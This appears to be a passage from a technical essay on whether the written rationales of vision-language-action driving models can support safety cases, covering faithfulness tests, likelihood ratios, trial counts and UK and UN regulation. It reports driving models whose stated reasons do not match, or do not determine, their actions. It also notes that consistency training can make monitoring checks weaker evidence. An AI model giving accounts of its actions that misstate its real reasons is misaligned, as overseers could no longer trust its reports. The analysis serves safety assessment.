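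The backup system needs its own safety argument. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using language models in driving and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure. Mayumu and colleagues suggest adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal limits on the car's motion, as a minimum standard when a monitor's confidence is low.

After an accident, a logged rationale is good evidence of what the model wrote. The text may have contributed to the accident, since false text can make Alpamayo 1.5 drive into a pedestrian. But the rationale explains why the car acted as it did only if it is faithful in that particular case, and average faithfulness over hundreds of other scenes cannot establish this.

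Investigators can treat the rationale as a hypothesis and test it. If the car logged its camera images, ego history, random seed and model version, they can rerun the decision with different rationale text or with a pedestrian removed from the images. They also need a record of any backup system, since in one Motional test an emergency system, rather than the planner, applied the brakes.

In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, published in June 2025, the UK Department for Transport expected explainability to help with no-blame investigations and with regulating vehicles in use. It called explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety", but it meant explainability in general, not text from a driving model. Logs that let investigators rerun a decision would serve the same purpose, with or without a rationale.

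### A worked example: slowing for pedestrians

The most demanding use of rationales in a safety argument is to show that the car acts for the right reasons, for example that it slows for pedestrians because it has recognised them.

Developers want to make such a claim because it extends beyond the scenes they have tested. Suppose every pedestrian in the tests used a crosswalk. A car that slows for the crosswalk markings would pass, but it might not slow for someone who steps out between parked cars. If the car slows because it recognises pedestrians, developers have better reason to expect it to slow there too.

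Suppose the developer argues that the model's text states the cause of the car's slowing, and the evidence is 1,000 scenes in which the car slowed and the model wrote "Slow down for the pedestrian". This argument has at least six defeaters.

| Defeater | How it undermines the claim | Why it is a real concern |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful text | The car may slow for the markings while the text cites the pedestrian | ORION's text matched its trajectory without determining it |
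| Missed objects | Text that omits a pedestrian is no evidence that the model recognised one | Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned crossing pedestrians within 10 metres only 62% of the time |
| Random seed | Another run on the same scene may produce a different reason | Alpamayo-R1's text varied on most clips |
| Silent failures | The car may stop slowing while the text stays the same | This pattern occurred in 14.3% of Alpamayo-R1's runs with blurred images, though the trajectory changes may have been small |
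| Untested conditions | The link between reason and action may fail at night or in rain | In a simulator unlike its training roads, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps that did not exist |
| Model updates | Results for one release may not apply to the next | Alpamayo-R1 responded far less to replaced text than Alpamayo 1.5 did |

The figure for crossing pedestrians comes from Nguyen and colleagues, and some of those pedestrians may already have left the car's path. An omission also doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a pedestrian, because it may have recognised one and written about something else. In either case, the text doesn't support the claim in that scene.

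Some of these defeaters are easier to answer than others. The developer can run each scene with many seeds and report how often the stated reason changes. Untested conditions are harder to address because the list of them is open-ended. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that several respondents to its call for evidence doubted whether self-driving cars would properly identify wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, or people who move differently. Even many correct rationales about other pedestrians would not resolve this doubt.

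Unfaithful text is the most damaging defeater, because the whole argument depends on inferring the cause of the car's action from the rationale. The developer could avoid that inference by testing the model on images with the pedestrian edited out and the crosswalk markings left in. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing. This result supports the claim directly, without the rationale.

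The rationale would add evidence only if such tests had already shown, across many scenes, that the stated reasons were usually the real reasons for the action. An assessor could then give some weight to the stated reason in a similar scene that had not been tested by removing the pedestrian.

### How much a correct rationale proves

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

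likelihood ratio = P(correct rationale | claim true) / P(correct rationale | claim false)

Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose one model slows because it recognises pedestrians, and its rationale correctly cites the pedestrian in 95% of scenes. Another model slows because of the crosswalk markings, but it generates its rationale from the same images and cites the pedestrian in 90% of scenes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, so one correct rationale would raise an assessor's confidence that a model slows because it recognises pedestrians from 50% to 51%. If both models cited the pedestrian equally often, as happens when the text and the action merely respond to the same image, the ratio would be 1 and the rationale would provide no evidence.

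Many correct rationales add up to strong evidence only if the assessor knows how often each model would produce them. Multiplying the ratios for 100 correct rationales gives about 220, which would make the claim almost certain if the assessor knew that the second model would cite the pedestrian in 90% of scenes and not 95%. Experiments on driving models have not measured these rates. If the second model might be just as good at describing pedestrians, even a thousand correct rationales would not show which model the assessor has.

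An incorrect rationale can be more informative than a correct one. With the same numbers, its ratio is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, which halves the odds of the claim. Rationales can therefore be more useful for raising doubts about a model than for removing them, which is consistent with their value for finding faults.

The same reasoning applies to automated checks of whether a rationale is consistent with the scene and the trajectory. With a perfect judge, a model that is faithful in the strict sense of *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* always passes, so the top of the fraction is 1:

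likelihood ratio = 1 / P(checks passed | text not faithful)

If unfaithful models pass 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.67. If training raises their pass rate to 95%, the ratio falls to 1.05. Training for consistency can make passing the check weaker evidence of faithfulness, unless it also makes the text more faithful.

Interventions can have much higher ratios. Suppose that removing the pedestrian stops the slowing in 80% of scenes if the claim is true, and in 10% if the car slows for the markings. If the slowing stops, the ratio is 8, which raises a 50% chance that the claim is true to 89%. If the car still slows, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, which lowers the chance to 18%. These percentages are invented too, but a developer could estimate the real ones from models built to slow for known reasons.

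### How many tests the claim needs

A good experiment on a few hundred scenes can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

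The experiments on rationales are far smaller. In the 157 cases where Manalu and colleagues removed an object that Alpamayo 1.5 had named, the new text never cited that object. By the same rule, this supports a failure rate below 3/157, or about 2%, but only for the text and only in similar scenes.

The trials have to be independent, so they are easy to overcount. A car that makes ten plans per second produces 36,000 in an hour, but if it met 40 pedestrians in that time, the developer has closer to 40 trials. The required number of trials also applies separately to each condition with its own claim, so 30,000 encounters in daylight don't establish the same failure rate at night.

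Even one failure per 10,000 pedestrian encounters may be too many. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 50 pedestrians a day would have five failures a day. Many would be harmless, for instance because the pedestrian waits, but some might not be.

This burden is one reason to want evidence about how a car makes its decisions. Koopman (2024) describes arguing safety by brute-force testing as a pervasive narrative, and defines a safety case more broadly, as an argument that engineering work has made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints. If rationales showed that a car slows for the right reasons, it should need fewer tests. But showing that the stated reasons are right in all but 1 of 10,000 scenes would itself take about 30,000 trials, each requiring an intervention as well as a drive.

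### Partial evidence and its limits

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, so a rationale doesn't have to prove a claim by itself. Suppose driving results have already raised the odds that a claim is true to 4 to 1, or 80%. An independent replacement or removal test with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. A correct rationale with a ratio of 1.06 would instead raise the probability to only about 81%. Evidence counts in full only if it is independent. If the correct rationale and the successful driving both depend on good images in the same easy scenes, counting them separately overstates the support.

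NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) states that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations improve safety auditing, though its only example is a sentence about moving left to leave more room for construction cones. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, a review, discusses chain-of-thought reasoning as a safety guardrail that keeps a model's logic in line with driving regulations. But a rationale that follows the rules can still accompany a trajectory that breaks them, so the guardrail works only if something checks or enforces that the trajectory matches the rationale.

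Tang and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, are more cautious. They separate three properties: whether the text fits the scene, whether the action relies on the text, and whether the car stays safe in closed-loop driving. A model can have one without the others. They describe these properties as targets for evaluation, not as evidence that current systems offer formal safety guarantees.

Mayumu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of current VLAs "cannot be relied upon for safety assurance". This conclusion is justified for rationales' claims about why a car acts, because a developer who wants to rely on rationales has to show that they are reliable, and no published experiment has done so for these claims. Mayumu and colleagues tested only Alpamayo-R1 on 100 clips, and some of their measures count harmless omissions as errors, so their data don't establish the conclusion for every model.

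That conclusion would be too strong if applied to all five uses. An engineer looking for faults doesn't need reliable text, and Mayumu and colleagues themselves propose a separate, smaller model to monitor the rationales.

### Positions of safety engineers and regulators

Few safety engineers have published a position on language rationales as evidence. One of the closest works is *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), which builds a safety case for the driving model SimLingo. It starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the system's functions and what would happen if each one failed. One of the five functions is to provide commentary on the driving scene, so the commentary is something the system has to get right.

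The detailed parts of the argument cover whether SimLingo rejects dangerous user instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as changing lanes or reversing. The paper says that explanations help passengers understand the car and feel safer, but leaves patterns for arguing about explainability to future work. The case assumes that SimLingo drives in the CARLA simulator, so even a complete version would not apply to a real car.

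The UK government has proposed judging self-driving cars mainly by how they drive. In June 2026, the consultation document in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten safety principles based on behaviours that assessors can test, such as responding to hazards and interacting safely with other road users. The draft leaves out explainability, which the department thinks other parts of the regulatory system should cover. It also sets no numerical safety target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether cars meet one. Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect.

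Of the 61 people and organisations who responded to an earlier version of this approach, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed, according to the department's summary of responses. The question also covered cyber resilience and driving without human monitoring, so the figures don't show how many respondents objected to omitting explainability. Respondents who wanted explainability to be included mostly argued that the public needs to understand why a car acted as it did to trust it. This is a weak argument for language rationales, because a plausible rationale can increase trust even if it is wrong about why the car acted as it did.

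A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, Regulation No. 185, would require manufacturers to provide a safety case. According to the consultation document, the case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and must help demonstrate that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). A developer could presumably include evidence about rationales, but it would have to support a specific claim, like any other evidence.

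### A minimum evidence package

A developer who wants a safety case to rely on the link between rationale and action should provide at least the following evidence:

- Version: a record of the exact release, including its weights, prompt, camera settings and sampling settings, and of the component whose trajectory the car follows. A smaller model trained from the tested one counts as a different release.
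- Control: a test that reinserts the model's own text and reproduces the original trajectory.
- Text replacement: separate tests that paraphrase the text, change an irrelevant detail, change only the reason, and change the decision. The results should show the direction of each response and how large it is compared with fully following the new text.
- Changes to the scene: tests that remove the object named in the rationale and, separately, a control object of similar size, at moments before the car reacts and with several seeds.
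- Operating conditions: enough independent scenes for each condition in the claim, with rates of omissions, contradictions and silent failures in text that nobody has screened.
- False text: closed-loop simulations that show whether the car stays safe when its rationale is wrong.

Tang and colleagues add two requirements for replacement tests. The inserted text has to be something the model could plausibly write in that scene, and the tester should judge the response at the same level of detail as the text. For example, "Yield to the pedestrian" should make the car yield, but it doesn't determine the exact trajectory.

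The developer should set the pass mark before running the tests, so that it can't decide afterwards that a 10% response is large enough. An independent group should also run at least some of the tests. Some respondents to the UK's call for evidence said the proposed approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases.

This package could support a limited claim, for example that in daylight on urban roads, removing the object cited in a rationale changes the planned manoeuvre in at least 95% of scenes where that object is the only reason to act. About 60 independent scenes are enough to support this with 95% confidence if the manoeuvre changes in every one. Investigators could then give a logged rationale some weight in similar conditions. The result would not show that the car is safe, because a 5% failure rate would be far too high.

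The developer has to repeat the tests after each update. It can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same scenes with the same seeds and reviewing only the cases where the outcome differs. It also needs some new scenes, since training may have tuned the new version to the old scenes. A summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a similar rule for automotive AI in general, under which retraining creates a new system version that needs validation, verification and assessment again.

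Regulators may not always ask to see the repeated tests. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating vehicle AI mainly through companies' own processes, including how they control changes to their models. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), model updates would then not need re-approval. A new release would get new replacement tests only if the company's procedures required them.
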